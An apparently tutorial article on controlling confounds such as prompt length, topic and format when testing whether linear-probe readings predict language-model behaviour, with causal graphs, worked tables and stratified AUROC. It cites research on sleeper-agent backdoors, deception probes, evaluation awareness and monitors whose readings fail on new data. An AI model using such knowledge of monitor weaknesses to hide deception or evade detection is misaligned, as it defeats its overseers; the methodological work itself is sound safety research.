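# Controlling confounds when testing whether probe readings predict model behaviour

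## What probe readings are and how they can mislead

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a score for a concept, such as deception, refusal or the recognition that a prompt is a test. A reading is the score on one run of the model. Probes became common in language research in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers used them to look for grammatical categories, and for simple properties such as sentence length, in a network's layers. Researchers' goals have since become more ambitious, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among those of its field monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how they will act in unseen situations.

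For that, a reading has to predict an outcome, meaning a measured behaviour of the model. Suppose a deception probe gives higher readings on the prompts where a model goes on to lie. The probe may have detected something related to lying, or the prompts that led to lies may also have been longer, with length raising both the reading and the rate of lying. In the second case, length would be a confounder, a common cause of both, and the correlation would exist even if the probe had nothing to do with deception.

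### How a model produces activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector of numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out what a standard layer does: an attention component gathers information from other token positions, a second component (the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at its own position, and both add their output to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after layer ℓ is

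h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

These vectors are the activations. The model turns the final layer's vector at the last token into a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

In models that generate text this way, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The activations at the last token of a prompt can therefore contain information about everything before it, such as the subject, whether there were lettered answer options, and the approximate length of the text. A probe can't work without this pooling of information, which also exposes it to confounding.

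### Fitting a probe and taking a reading

A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is an activation vector, w is a direction with the same number of dimensions, and b is a constant. To find w, researchers collect examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the activations on each.

Logistic regression turns w·h + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The language model's weights stay fixed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a nine-way version at the last prompt token and measures accuracy only on held-out trials. The other common method, difference of means, needs no optimisation. It sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

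Either method uses whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples. For example, activations might have only two coordinates, the first rising with deception and the second with prompt length. If the deceptive examples average (3, 4) and the honest ones (1, 1), the difference of means is (2, 3), so length gets more weight than deception. An honest run on a long prompt, at (1, 6), then has a reading of 2×1 + 3×6 = 20, while a deceptive run on a short prompt, at (3, 1), has a reading of 2×3 + 3×1 = 9.

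A reading also depends on the layer and on the tokens. Many researchers use the last prompt token, where the model has processed the whole prompt but written nothing. Others average over the prompt or the response. This choice can determine whether the readings show any separation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), last-token readings separated test-like from deployment-like prompts in the middle-to-late layers of five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they were near chance at all but the first few layers, and the paper adds a reading averaged over all prompt tokens for that model. *Don't Ask* (2026) averages over response tokens and divides the difference of means by the variance in each coordinate. Without that division, the separation collapsed or changed sign across ranges of layers because one coordinate had an enormous variance.

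The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC), which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. For example, suppose the model lied in three runs, with readings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and did not lie in three others, with readings of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each lying run with each of the others gives nine pairs. The lying run has the higher reading in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the reading tends to be higher for negative cases. The AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so it does not show how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce. It also does not show why the positives rank higher.

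Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden dangerous policy that appears only after a trigger. The experimenters built a difference-of-means direction from pairs as simple as a yes and a no answer to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. They explained this result by saying that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. That separation helps detection, but it also means that the AUROC alone gives little reason to think that this direction represents danger in particular.

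### Four claims about a probe

Papers and their readers often run together four claims:

- Separation: the probe scores examples with one label above examples with the other.
- Prediction: the reading on a run carries information about what the model does on that run.
- Prediction beyond covariates: the reading still carries such information once prompt length, topic, format or other named variables are known.
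- Causation: the part of the activations that the probe responds to influences the behaviour, so that changing it would change what the model does.

Separation is enough for exploratory interpretation. Barez and colleagues count comparing layers, auditing a model for encoded sensitive information and generating hypotheses among the proper uses of probes. But separation does not guarantee that a probe will predict behaviour. Deception probes are commonly trained on activations recorded under an honest and a deceptive instruction, so the label marks whether the instruction was deceptive, not whether the model lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applied such probes to a model's own responses in a game and found that they did not rank actual lying consistently.

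A monitor needs to predict bad runs, and a reading can do this even if it only tracks prompt length, as long as bad runs have long prompts. Sharkey and colleagues allow that merely correlated activations may sometimes be acceptable, provided the correlation holds on new data. It may not hold. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used readings taken just before a model began its reasoning to predict whether it would emit a certain marker. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another direction reached 0.931 on one benchmark, BBH, but fell below chance on WildChat, so a monitor chosen for its BBH score would have ranked pairs of WildChat runs in the wrong order more often than not.

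Assessing honesty requires more of a probe, because its reading must reflect the model's honesty and not the prompt's style. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested existing deception probes on sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, personas such as a medieval peasant, and actors' lines that the model only had to recite or translate. The probes often raised false alarms. Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same question can remove some of the ambiguity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this by sampling each prompt up to 16 times, which left between 197 and 601 usable questions per model.

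Welfare assessment has the same need. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, derived "emotion vectors" for 171 emotion words by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each emotion, and then recording the activations as the model processed those stories. Stories about fear presumably differ from stories about pride in setting and vocabulary too. Before anyone treats a high fear reading as a fact about the model's state, it should at least outperform a description of the prompt's topic. (Whether such a state involves any feeling is a further question, which Anthropic leaves open and which none of the four claims would settle.)

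Causation matters to anyone who wants to explain a mechanism or to control behaviour by editing it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Activations at one layer may predict refusal accurately, but an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. Prediction alone cannot rule this out. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed components of a model's activations and measured how many of its true/false answers flipped. Removing components that weighed heavily in a truth probe, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped about 6% of answers. Removing the same number of components that weighed heavily in the probe and to which the answer was especially sensitive flipped 13% to 27%.

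A component can also cause a behaviour without predicting when it occurs. For example, a component that pushes the model towards refusal by the same amount on every run helps cause refusals, but measuring that push doesn't help predict which runs end in refusal.

### How length, topic and format move both sides

A feature of the prompt can produce a false correlation only if it affects both the reading and the outcome. If it affects only the reading, it adds noise.

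Prompt length can easily affect both the reading and the behaviour. A probe whose positive training examples were long will tend to score long prompts higher, as in the two-coordinate example above. A long prompt may also bury an instruction under pages of other text, which may make the model more likely to violate it. The reading would then predict violations only because it tracks prompt length.

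Topic can be a confound. For example, a probe for harmful intent might be fitted on requests about weapons and drugs. A chemistry student's question about explosives shares much of the vocabulary of those requests, so it may both raise the probe's reading and make a refusal more likely, even though the student intends no harm.

Format is the layout of a prompt, not its subject. Test questions are often multiple choice and ordinary requests rarely are, so a probe for evaluation awareness may respond to lettered options. Those options also constrain the model's behaviour, because a model that has to reply with one letter has little room to hedge or ask a question.

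Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much of this surface information one popular scoring set contains. The set has 400 items labelled "testing" or "deployment". Noël fitted a classifier to word counts, without using any model's activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out items. Words such as "choice" and "choices" pointed to testing, while "write" and "message" pointed to deployment. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595 on this set and 0.799 on a second set, which contains harmful and harmless instructions. A direction that tracked only format could therefore separate the labels in the first set well, and this separation is what most probe studies would report. The result does not show that any particular probe tracks only format, and Noël draws no conclusion about whether models represent being tested.

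Wording and style can also confound probe readings. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that probes fitted on narrow data appear to rely on hedging, shorter responses and a change in register, while those fitted on more diverse data can learn something that generalises beyond these cues.

### The 32-model syntax study

Besides comparing runs of one model, researchers compare different models to see whether those with better probe scores behave better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) did this for English grammar with 32 openly available models of up to 8 billion parameters.

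Agarwal and colleagues fitted three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree, the diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. The best known, the structural probe, projects the activations so that squared distances between words approximate their distances in the tree. Its score is the share of correct links recovered, so four links out of six gives 0.67. The outcome was accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sub-datasets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence (one might end in "donate" and the other in "donates"), and a model succeeds if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. The researchers then fitted a straight line, accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score, with one data point per model.

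| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

The p-value is the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relation, and adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains. None of the three fits is significant. Among the 13 groups of grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (the match between "herself" and the noun it refers to) had a significant relation, for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because the score of a control probe for word meaning, with no syntax in its training target, also significantly predicted accuracy on a grammatical phenomenon, irregular forms.

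The overall result does not rule out a relation. The slope and p-value for the structural probe imply a 95% interval for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30, so ten extra points of probe score could go with anything from a very slight loss of accuracy to a gain of three points. Several of the 32 models also come from the same families, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, so they are not 32 independent cases.

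The correlation between probe readings and errors across models doesn't determine the correlation across prompts within a model, or vice versa. Suppose two models each have an error rate of 30%. In each, the half of runs with readings above that model's average go wrong 40% of the time, and the other half go wrong 20% of the time. If readings average 2 in one model and 5 in the other, the average reading is unrelated to the error rate across models, although readings are useful for predicting errors within each model. Conversely, larger models may have higher readings and fewer errors, while readings within any one model don't help predict which prompts will cause errors.

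The confounders also differ. When every model receives the same prompts, size, training data and the general quality of the activations can explain a difference between models, but prompt length cannot. Agarwal and colleagues designed their control probe to capture the general quality of the activations. Within one model, size, training data and activation quality are constant, and the confounders are prompt length, topic and format.

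The choice of prompts can also change how models rank against each other on probe scores. Noël scored four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 36 pairs of framings around identical task text. Depending on the framing, the correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. Four models is a very small sample, but the correlation also took both signs in two other model families.

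Agarwal and colleagues also ran two checks sentence by sentence, which come closer to testing prediction within a model. On four difficult sub-datasets, they asked whether the probe found the one link most relevant to the grammatical contrast, and whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of the four, the two results agreed only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. For the second check, they compared probe scores between the sentences that a model got right and those it got wrong. At least five models had significantly higher scores on the sentences they got right in only 8 of the 67 sub-datasets. This comparison is fairly clean because the sentences within a sub-dataset come from templates and vary little in format and construction. But it has limited power where models rarely fail. For example, a model with 98% accuracy on 1,000 pairs provides only 20 failures to compare with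 980 successes.

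## Which variables to control for, and which to leave alone

Prompts outside templated benchmarks like the one in the grammar study usually differ in many ways, and researchers must decide which differences to control for. Controlling for a variable, or conditioning on it, means comparing only runs that share its value. Researchers can do this by sorting runs into groups or by adding the variable to a regression. Collecting only runs of one kind also conditions on a variable, and researchers can easily do this without noticing.

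Controlling for every recorded variable can create false associations. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) examined how adding one more control affects bias in 18 small causal graphs. The added control reduces bias in six graphs, makes no difference in five and increases it in seven.

### A causal graph of one run

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Following the arrows from a variable can never lead back to it.

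Suppose an online shop uses a language model as its assistant and forbids it to mention competitors. The outcome is whether a response breaks this rule. The reading comes from a probe for rule-breaking at the last token of the prompt. The researcher also records the prompt's length, topic and format, and the length of the response. A plausible graph has these arrows:

- Prompt length → reading, and prompt length → outcome. The probe may partly track length, and a long prompt may bury the rule.
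- Topic → reading, and topic → outcome. A question about prices may resemble the probe's positive training examples, and it also invites comparison with other shops.
- Format → reading, and format → response length. Lettered options may shift the reading, and they keep the response short.
- Reading → response length, and response length → outcome. A longer response has more room for a competitor's name.
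- Reading → outcome. This is the arrow in dispute.

A reading is a number the researcher computes, and it can't itself affect the model. An arrow out of the reading stands for the influence of the part of the activations that the probe responds to. The three features of the prompt act only through the prompt text, which this first version of the graph leaves out.

Jin and Rinard (2024) point out in *Latent Causal Probing* that leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is also an assumption. The list has no arrow from prompt length to response length, so anyone who uses it assumes that prompt length has no direct effect on response length. Jin and Rinard's own graph covers the language model's training, the probe's training and the final measurement. The process that generates the data can affect a probe's accuracy through the language model's training text, the probe's training labels, and the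 labels used to score the probe. Only the first route is relevant to their question of whether the language model learned the concept.

### Fork, chain and collider

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, build the theory from three patterns of arrows.

In a fork, one variable affects two others, as in reading ← prompt length → outcome. Suppose half the prompts are long. On long prompts, 80% of runs have a high reading and 40% break the rule. On short prompts, 20% have a high reading and 10% break the rule. Within each group the reading and the outcome are independent. The rates of rule-breaking are then:

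| Runs compared | High reading | Low reading |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 16% |
| Long only | 40% | 40% |
| Short only | 10% | 10% |

The 18-point gap arises because most high readings come from long prompts. It disappears, as it should, when the researcher controls for prompt length.

In a chain, one variable passes on the effect of another, as in reading → response length → outcome. Suppose half the runs have high readings, and 80% of those runs produce long responses, against 20% of the rest. If 40% of long responses and 10% of short ones break the rule, the table is the same as before, except that "long" and "short" now describe responses. Controlling for response length again removes the gap, but here the gap was a real effect, mediated by response length. The researcher can't distinguish the two cases from the table alone, and has to know that prompt length is set before the reading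 and response length after it.

*The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of the same book, gives a medical version. Men and women take a drug at different rates in one dataset, and the pooled figures make the drug look harmful. Adjusting for gender, which affects who takes the drug, gives recovery rates of 83% with it and 78% without. If the third variable were instead blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug affects, the pooled figures would be the right ones to use.

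In a collider, two variables affect a third, as when a high reading and a broken rule each make a reviewer more likely to flag a run (reading → flag ← outcome). A collider creates no association between its causes unless someone conditions on it. Pearl and colleagues give the example of a college that awards scholarships for musical talent or high grades. Talent and grades may be unrelated among students in general, but a scholarship holder with no musical talent very probably has high grades. Conditioning on an effect of the collider, such as a reviewer's imperfect memory of which runs had flags, creates a weaker association of the same kind.

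### Blocking paths

Real graphs combine these patterns into longer paths, where a path is any route along the arrows, regardless of their direction. A set of control variables blocks a path if either of two conditions holds:

- The path contains a fork or chain whose middle variable is in the set.
- The path contains a collider, and the set includes neither the collider nor any of its descendants (the variables that it affects, directly or through others).

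If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. They are then independent given the set, provided the graph is correct. If any path stays open, they are almost always dependent. The exceptions are numerical coincidences, such as two effects that cancel exactly.

Someone who wants the effect of the reading on the outcome needs to block the false paths while leaving the causal ones open. Pearl's back-door criterion gives a sufficient condition. No control may be a descendant of the reading, and the controls must block every path between the reading and the outcome that has an arrow into the reading. These are the back-door paths, and the shop's graph has three:

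- reading ← prompt length → outcome
- reading ← topic → outcome
- reading ← format → response length → outcome

Controlling for prompt length blocks the first path, and controlling for topic blocks the second. Either format or response length would block the third, but response length is a descendant of the reading, so the researcher should use format. Prompt length, topic and format together therefore meet the criterion. They would still meet it if long prompts did produce long responses, because that extra path also runs through prompt length. Controlling for these three variables leaves both causal paths open, the direct one and the one through response length.

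With a valid set of controls z, the probability of the outcome if someone set the reading to r is

P(outcome | do(reading = r)) = Σ P(outcome | reading = r, z) × P(z),

where the sum runs over the values of z. The "do" marks a change that someone makes, as opposed to a value that turns up. In the fork example, half the prompts are long, so the formula gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% for both high and low readings, and an effect of zero. The uncorrected figures were 34% and 16%.

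*The Effects of Interventions* derives a check from this. If two different sets of controls both meet the criterion, they must give the same answer, so if their answers differ by more than sampling error, the graph is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both sets may omit the same unmeasured confounder. This is one reason Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses about which activations matter to a model, and would confirm those hypotheses by other means, such as intervening on the activations.

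The back-door criterion selects controls for the causal claim about a probe. For the claim that a reading predicts beyond covariates, the choice of controls depends on what the user of the reading already knows. If the shop wants to stop bad responses before the model writes them, it needs to know whether the reading adds to the information available at the end of the prompt, regardless of what causes what. It can't use response length, because the response doesn't exist yet.

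### Prior, concurrent and later variables

Researchers rarely know the full causal graph, but they usually know whether each variable took its value before or after the probe reading, so they can start by sorting the variables by timing.

| Timing | Examples | Usual result of controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: fixed before the reading | Prompt length, system prompt, earlier turns | Removes confounding, with some exceptions |
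| Concurrent: measured at the same tokens | Output entropy, another probe's reading | May remove confounding, part of the effect, or both |
| Later: produced after the reading | Response length, a judge's filter | Removes part of the effect or creates a false association |

Most confounders are prior variables. One is the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, when it differs between runs. A stern system prompt may make violations rarer and also shift the reading. Earlier turns of a conversation can also affect both. If the assistant has already named a competitor, it may well do so again, and the name in the text may also raise the reading. But controlling for earlier turns narrows the question. If the activations in the first turn led the model to name the competitor, holding the conversation history constant excludes that influence and leaves only the influence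 of the activations at the current reading.

A variable that affects the outcome but not the reading can't confound the relationship between them. It is still worth controlling for, because it explains some of the variation in the outcome and so makes the estimate more precise. Controlling for a variable that affects only the reading usually makes the estimate less precise.

Controlling for a variable that affects the probe reading but not the behaviour can also increase bias from an unmeasured confounder. For example, the punctuation mark at the end of a prompt might strongly shift a last-token reading but have no influence on behaviour. Suppose the reading has no effect on the outcome, but an unmeasured confounder produces a false slope of 0.2, with every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the punctuation mark has a correlation of 0.8 with the reading, controlling for it in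 a linear model raises the false slope to 0.2 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.56. The control removes harmless variation in the reading, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains. Cinelli and colleagues list this "bias amplification" among the reasons not to control for every prior variable.

M-bias can arise when a researcher conditions on a prior variable that is a collider, meaning that two other variables both affect it. Suppose a benchmark includes only prompts that are elaborately worded or difficult. Suppose also that elaborate wording raises the reading, difficulty raises the failure rate, and the two are unrelated among prompts in general. The path reading ← wording → inclusion ← difficulty → outcome is closed until someone conditions on inclusion, which using only benchmark prompts does. Within the benchmark, every plainly worded prompt is difficult, so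 low readings go with failures. The researcher can close the path again by controlling for wording or difficulty.

It is harder to decide whether to control for concurrent variables such as output entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the probe uses a middle layer, the later layers compute the output partly from the activations it scores, so entropy may be a mediator. But entropy may also reflect the difficulty of the prompt, a confounder. Controlling for entropy would then partly control for difficulty, because conditioning on a descendant of a confounder blocks some of the confounder's influence. Entropy can play both roles at once, and a weaker association after controlling for it is compatible with either. A researcher who can't determine the causal order can draw several plausible causal graphs and check how much the result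 depends on which graph they use.

Another probe's reading at the same token and layer can't be a mediator, because both readings come from the same vector and neither changes it. The readings may share causes, however, and the probes may have nearly the same direction. If a deception probe and a rule-breaking probe give nearly identical scores, controlling for one leaves little but noise in the other. A null result would then show that the probes are redundant, but the activations they respond to could still play a part in the behaviour.

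Controlling for response length, one of the later variables, causes two problems. It removes part of the effect, because response length is a mediator in the shop's graph. It also opens the path reading → response length ← random choice → outcome, because response length is a collider. The model's words are sampled partly at random, and an early random choice may lead to a long comparison of shops, which both lengthens the response and makes a competitor's name more likely.

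The birth-weight paradox in epidemiology, which Cinelli and colleagues describe, has the same structure. Infants of smokers died more often than other infants, but among infants with low birth weight, they died less often. If a low-weight infant's mother did not smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, such as a birth defect, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking. Likewise, when a run with a low reading produces a long response, something else probably made it long.

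Whether a control is good depends on more than its timing. Controlling for a later variable that depends on the reading and has no other connection to the outcome adds no bias, although it makes the estimate less precise. Whether a variable counts as later also depends on where the researcher takes the reading. If the reading is an average over the tokens of the response, response length no longer comes after it.

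### Datasets of flagged runs

Filtering the data controls for the variable used to filter, but the analysis doesn't show it. Pearl and colleagues give a simple example in which someone tosses two coins and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. Let one coin be the probe reading, with 1 for high, and the other the outcome, with 1 for a broken rule. Of 100 runs, each combination occurs in 25. Suppose someone then drops the runs where both are 0.

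| Reading | Outcome | Runs | Runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Among the runs kept, the outcome is 1 (a broken rule) in 25 of the 50 with a high reading and in all 25 with a low one. A low reading therefore always means a broken rule in the filtered data, even though the reading does not predict the outcome in the full data. Counting ties as half, the AUROC falls from 0.5 in the full data to 0.25 in the filtered data.

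Many collections of incidents have this form. A company may save the runs that its monitor flagged and the runs that users complained about, and delete the rest. If the monitor uses a probe, or anything that correlates with one, a run with a low reading enters the collection only because something went wrong. This selection makes a good probe look worse as well. Suppose there are 50 runs with a high reading and 50 with a low one, and the rule is broken in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The AUROC is 0.80. Deleting the 40 runs with a low reading where the rule was not broken lowers it to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

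An imperfect filter biases the comparison less. Pearl and colleagues add an unreliable witness who reports hearing the bell in half of the cases where it was silent. A judge model that lets through half of the uneventful runs has the same effect. In the two-coin example, 50% of the runs that pass with a high reading then have an outcome of 1, compared with 67% of those with a low reading.

Filtering can also make a probe look better than it is. A researcher may clean a dataset by discarding "ambiguous" runs, where the probe and a judge disagree. In the two-coin example, this leaves only the runs where both coins are 1 or both are 0, so a worthless probe gets an AUROC of 1.

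Selecting runs on the outcome alone is much less harmful. Researchers often balance a dataset by keeping every violation and an equal number of other runs chosen at random. This changes the rate of violations and can distort the estimated effect size, but Cinelli and colleagues show that it can't create an association between the reading and the outcome if the reading has no effect and no other path connects them. It also leaves the expected AUROC unchanged, because random sampling within each outcome preserves the distribution of readings for that outcome. Someone who must filter on both variables can save a random tenth of the uneventful runs and count each of them ten times.

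### Why nobody can control for the whole prompt

Prompt length, topic and format affect a run only through the prompt text, so a fuller graph has arrows from each of these features to the text, and from the text to the reading, the response length and the outcome. This adds a back-door path, reading ← prompt text → outcome. Controlling for the three features does not block this path, because prompts also differ in tone, vocabulary and the shops they name. Blocking it completely would require controlling for the text itself.

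But the text also determines the reading. Activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, which *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also relies on. If the weights stay the same, a reading at the end of the prompt therefore depends only on the prompt. Across a thousand runs of one prompt, the readings are identical apart from tiny rounding differences, while the outcomes vary with the random choice of words. Repeated sampling can estimate how often a prompt leads to a violation, but it provides no high and low readings to compare within that prompt.

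Every group that consists of a single prompt therefore fails the overlap condition, which requires each group of runs in a comparison to contain both high and low readings. The adjustment formula also fails, because it needs the rate of violations among runs with that exact prompt and a high reading, and many prompts never produce a high reading.

In the closest published parallel, *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) study how an email's polite or rude tone affects the time it takes to get a reply. Topic and writing level may confound the comparison. Adjusting for the entire text to control for them is a problem because the text also determines the tone, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1.

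They adjust for a summary of each text. They train a language model to make two predictions of the outcome from each text, one as if its tone were polite and one as if it were rude, and use the pair of predictions as the control variable. The pair keeps the information in the text that matters to the outcome and discards information that only reveals the tone, so emails with the same pair can still differ in tone. The method assumes that the confounding parts of the text do not determine the tone, and researchers can check this by testing how well the pair predicts the tone.

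The same procedure could apply to high and low readings, but the causal interpretation would be shakier because a prompt's writer doesn't directly choose its reading. By contrast, a writer can make an email more polite without changing its topic.

Controlling for the rest of the model's activations doesn't solve the problem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, even after training, so grouping runs by the full activation vector amounts to grouping them by prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the full set of next-token probabilities. Both proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A single number, such as a reading or the output entropy, keeps far less information, so different prompts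 can share it.

Information theory leads to a similar limit. Processing a text can't add information to it, a classical theorem that *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) discusses. A probe reading taken at the end of a prompt therefore adds nothing for an ideal predictor that already has the prompt. Real predictors are not ideal, however, so a reading may still improve on what a particular classifier can extract from the text. *Conditional probing* (2021) compares this to decrypting a message, which adds no information about the message's sentiment but lets a simple classifier detect it.

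When researchers report that a reading "survives controls", they have always controlled only for the summaries of the prompt that they chose. If the association survives controls for length, topic and format, tone might still explain it. Controlling for tone as well would address this, but it would leave fewer prompts in each group. With five levels each of length, topic, format and tone, there are 625 combinations, so 1,000 distinct prompts would average 1.6 per combination, too few for most groups to contain both high and low readings.

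## Comparing readings within groups of similar prompts

The simplest way to control for a few features of the prompt is to sort the runs into strata, groups that share the same values of the chosen covariates, and compare high and low readings only within each stratum. This requires no assumption about the form of the relationship between a covariate, such as prompt length, and the behaviour. Each stratum needs enough runs, however, so researchers usually stratify by only one or two covariates at a time.

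### A thousand prompts, long and short

Suppose the online shop runs its assistant once on each of 1,000 prompts, half long and half short. The behaviour of interest is again naming a competitor.

| Prompts | Reading | Runs | With behaviour | Without | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | High | 400 | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Long | Low | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Short | High | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
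| Short | Low | 400 | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| All | High | 500 | 260 | 240 | 52% |
| All | Low | 500 | 140 | 360 | 28% |

The odds of the behaviour are the number of runs with it divided by the number without it. Over all prompts, the odds are 260/240 for high readings and 140/360 for low ones, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.79. Within each stratum the odds ratio is 1, which means no association: (240/160) / (60/40) = 1 for long prompts and (20/80) / (80/320) = 1 for short ones. The pooled association arises only because long prompts make up 80% of the high-reading runs and 20% of the low-reading ones.

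With dozens of strata, a researcher needs a single summary. Let a and b be the numbers of high-reading runs with and without the behaviour in a stratum, c and d the same for low-reading runs, and n the total. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is

OR = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n),

where both sums run over the strata. In the example, the numerator is 240 × 40 / 500 + 20 × 320 / 500 = 19.2 + 12.8 = 32. The denominator is 160 × 60 / 500 + 80 × 80 / 500, which is also 32, so the ratio is 1.

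The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is used to check whether the summary differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. If the reading and the behaviour were independent within a stratum, the expected value of a would be E = (a + b)(a + c) / n, with variance V = (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) / (n²(n − 1)). The test statistic is (Σ(a − E))² / ΣV, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. (Some versions subtract 0.5 from the absolute value of the sum before squaring it.) Here the expected values are 240 and 20, the same as the observed values, so the statistic is 0. The same test on the pooled table gives about 60, which would look like very strong evidence for the probe. The stratified test also has reasonable power, because the variances add up to 32 and so 12 more high-reading runs with the behaviour than expected would have been significant.

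Both methods can miss associations that run in opposite directions in different strata. Suppose the behaviour appeared in 64% of high-reading runs and 45% of low-reading runs among long prompts, but in 5% and 24% among short prompts. If each of these four groups had 100 runs, the summary odds ratio would be exactly 1 and the test statistic would be 0. Researchers should therefore look at each stratum's result before combining them.

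A change in the odds ratio after stratifying also does not prove confounding. Suppose the behaviour's rate is 80% for high readings and 50% for low readings in one stratum, and 50% and 20% in the other. The odds ratio is 4 in both. If the strata are the same size and high readings are equally common in each, length cannot confound the comparison. Yet the pooled rates are 65% and 35%, which give an odds ratio of 3.4. The difference in rates avoids this problem, since it is 30 points in each stratum and overall.

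### AUROC within strata

Splitting readings into high and low discards information, and the cutoff is arbitrary. The within-stratum AUROC avoids both problems by using the readings themselves. It is the chance that a randomly chosen run with the behaviour has a higher reading than a randomly chosen run without it from the same stratum, with ties counting as half.

The ordinary, pooled AUROC mixes these pairs with pairs from different strata. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which examines predictors of whether a model's reasoning will succeed, writes it as

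AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same stratum. In the shop's data there are 400 × 600 = 240,000 pairs of a run with the behaviour and a run without it. Of these, 100,000 lie within a stratum and have an AUROC of 0.5. The other 140,000 match a long prompt with a short one and have an AUROC of 0.71. The pooled value is 0.625, all of it due to length.

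As the strata become smaller and more numerous, λ shrinks and the pooled AUROC becomes a poorer measure of discrimination within them. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured this effect by treating each question as a stratum. It used measures of a model's certainty, rather than probe readings, to predict whether an answer was correct. One measure, the logit gap, had a pooled AUROC of 0.799. Its AUROC was 0.801 for pairs of answers to different questions but only 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question. The same-question result barely affected the pooled value because, on average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. The AUROC was higher for different-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

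Researchers have to decide how to weight each stratum when averaging AUROCs. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how models cope with harder variations of the same problem templates, weights each template by its number of incorrect–correct pairs. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives every problem equal weight. Suppose one stratum has 50 runs with the behaviour, 50 without, and an AUROC of 0.6, while another has one run with it, nine without, and an AUROC of 1. The average is 0.80 with equal weights but 0.60 when weighted by pairs, because the first stratum has 2,500 of the 2,509 pairs. Weighting by pairs is usually less noisy, but a few strata with many pairs can dominate the result. Under either method, strata where every run has the same outcome are excluded because they contain no pairs.

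Prompts can also be grouped by source. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* separated test-like prompts from deployment-like ones. Within a fixed pool of prompts, however, its readings were only weakly related to a judge's scores for the model's verbalised awareness, as shown in an appendix. A probe can therefore distinguish two collections of prompts well without helping much to predict which prompts within one collection will produce the behaviour.

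### Matching and binning

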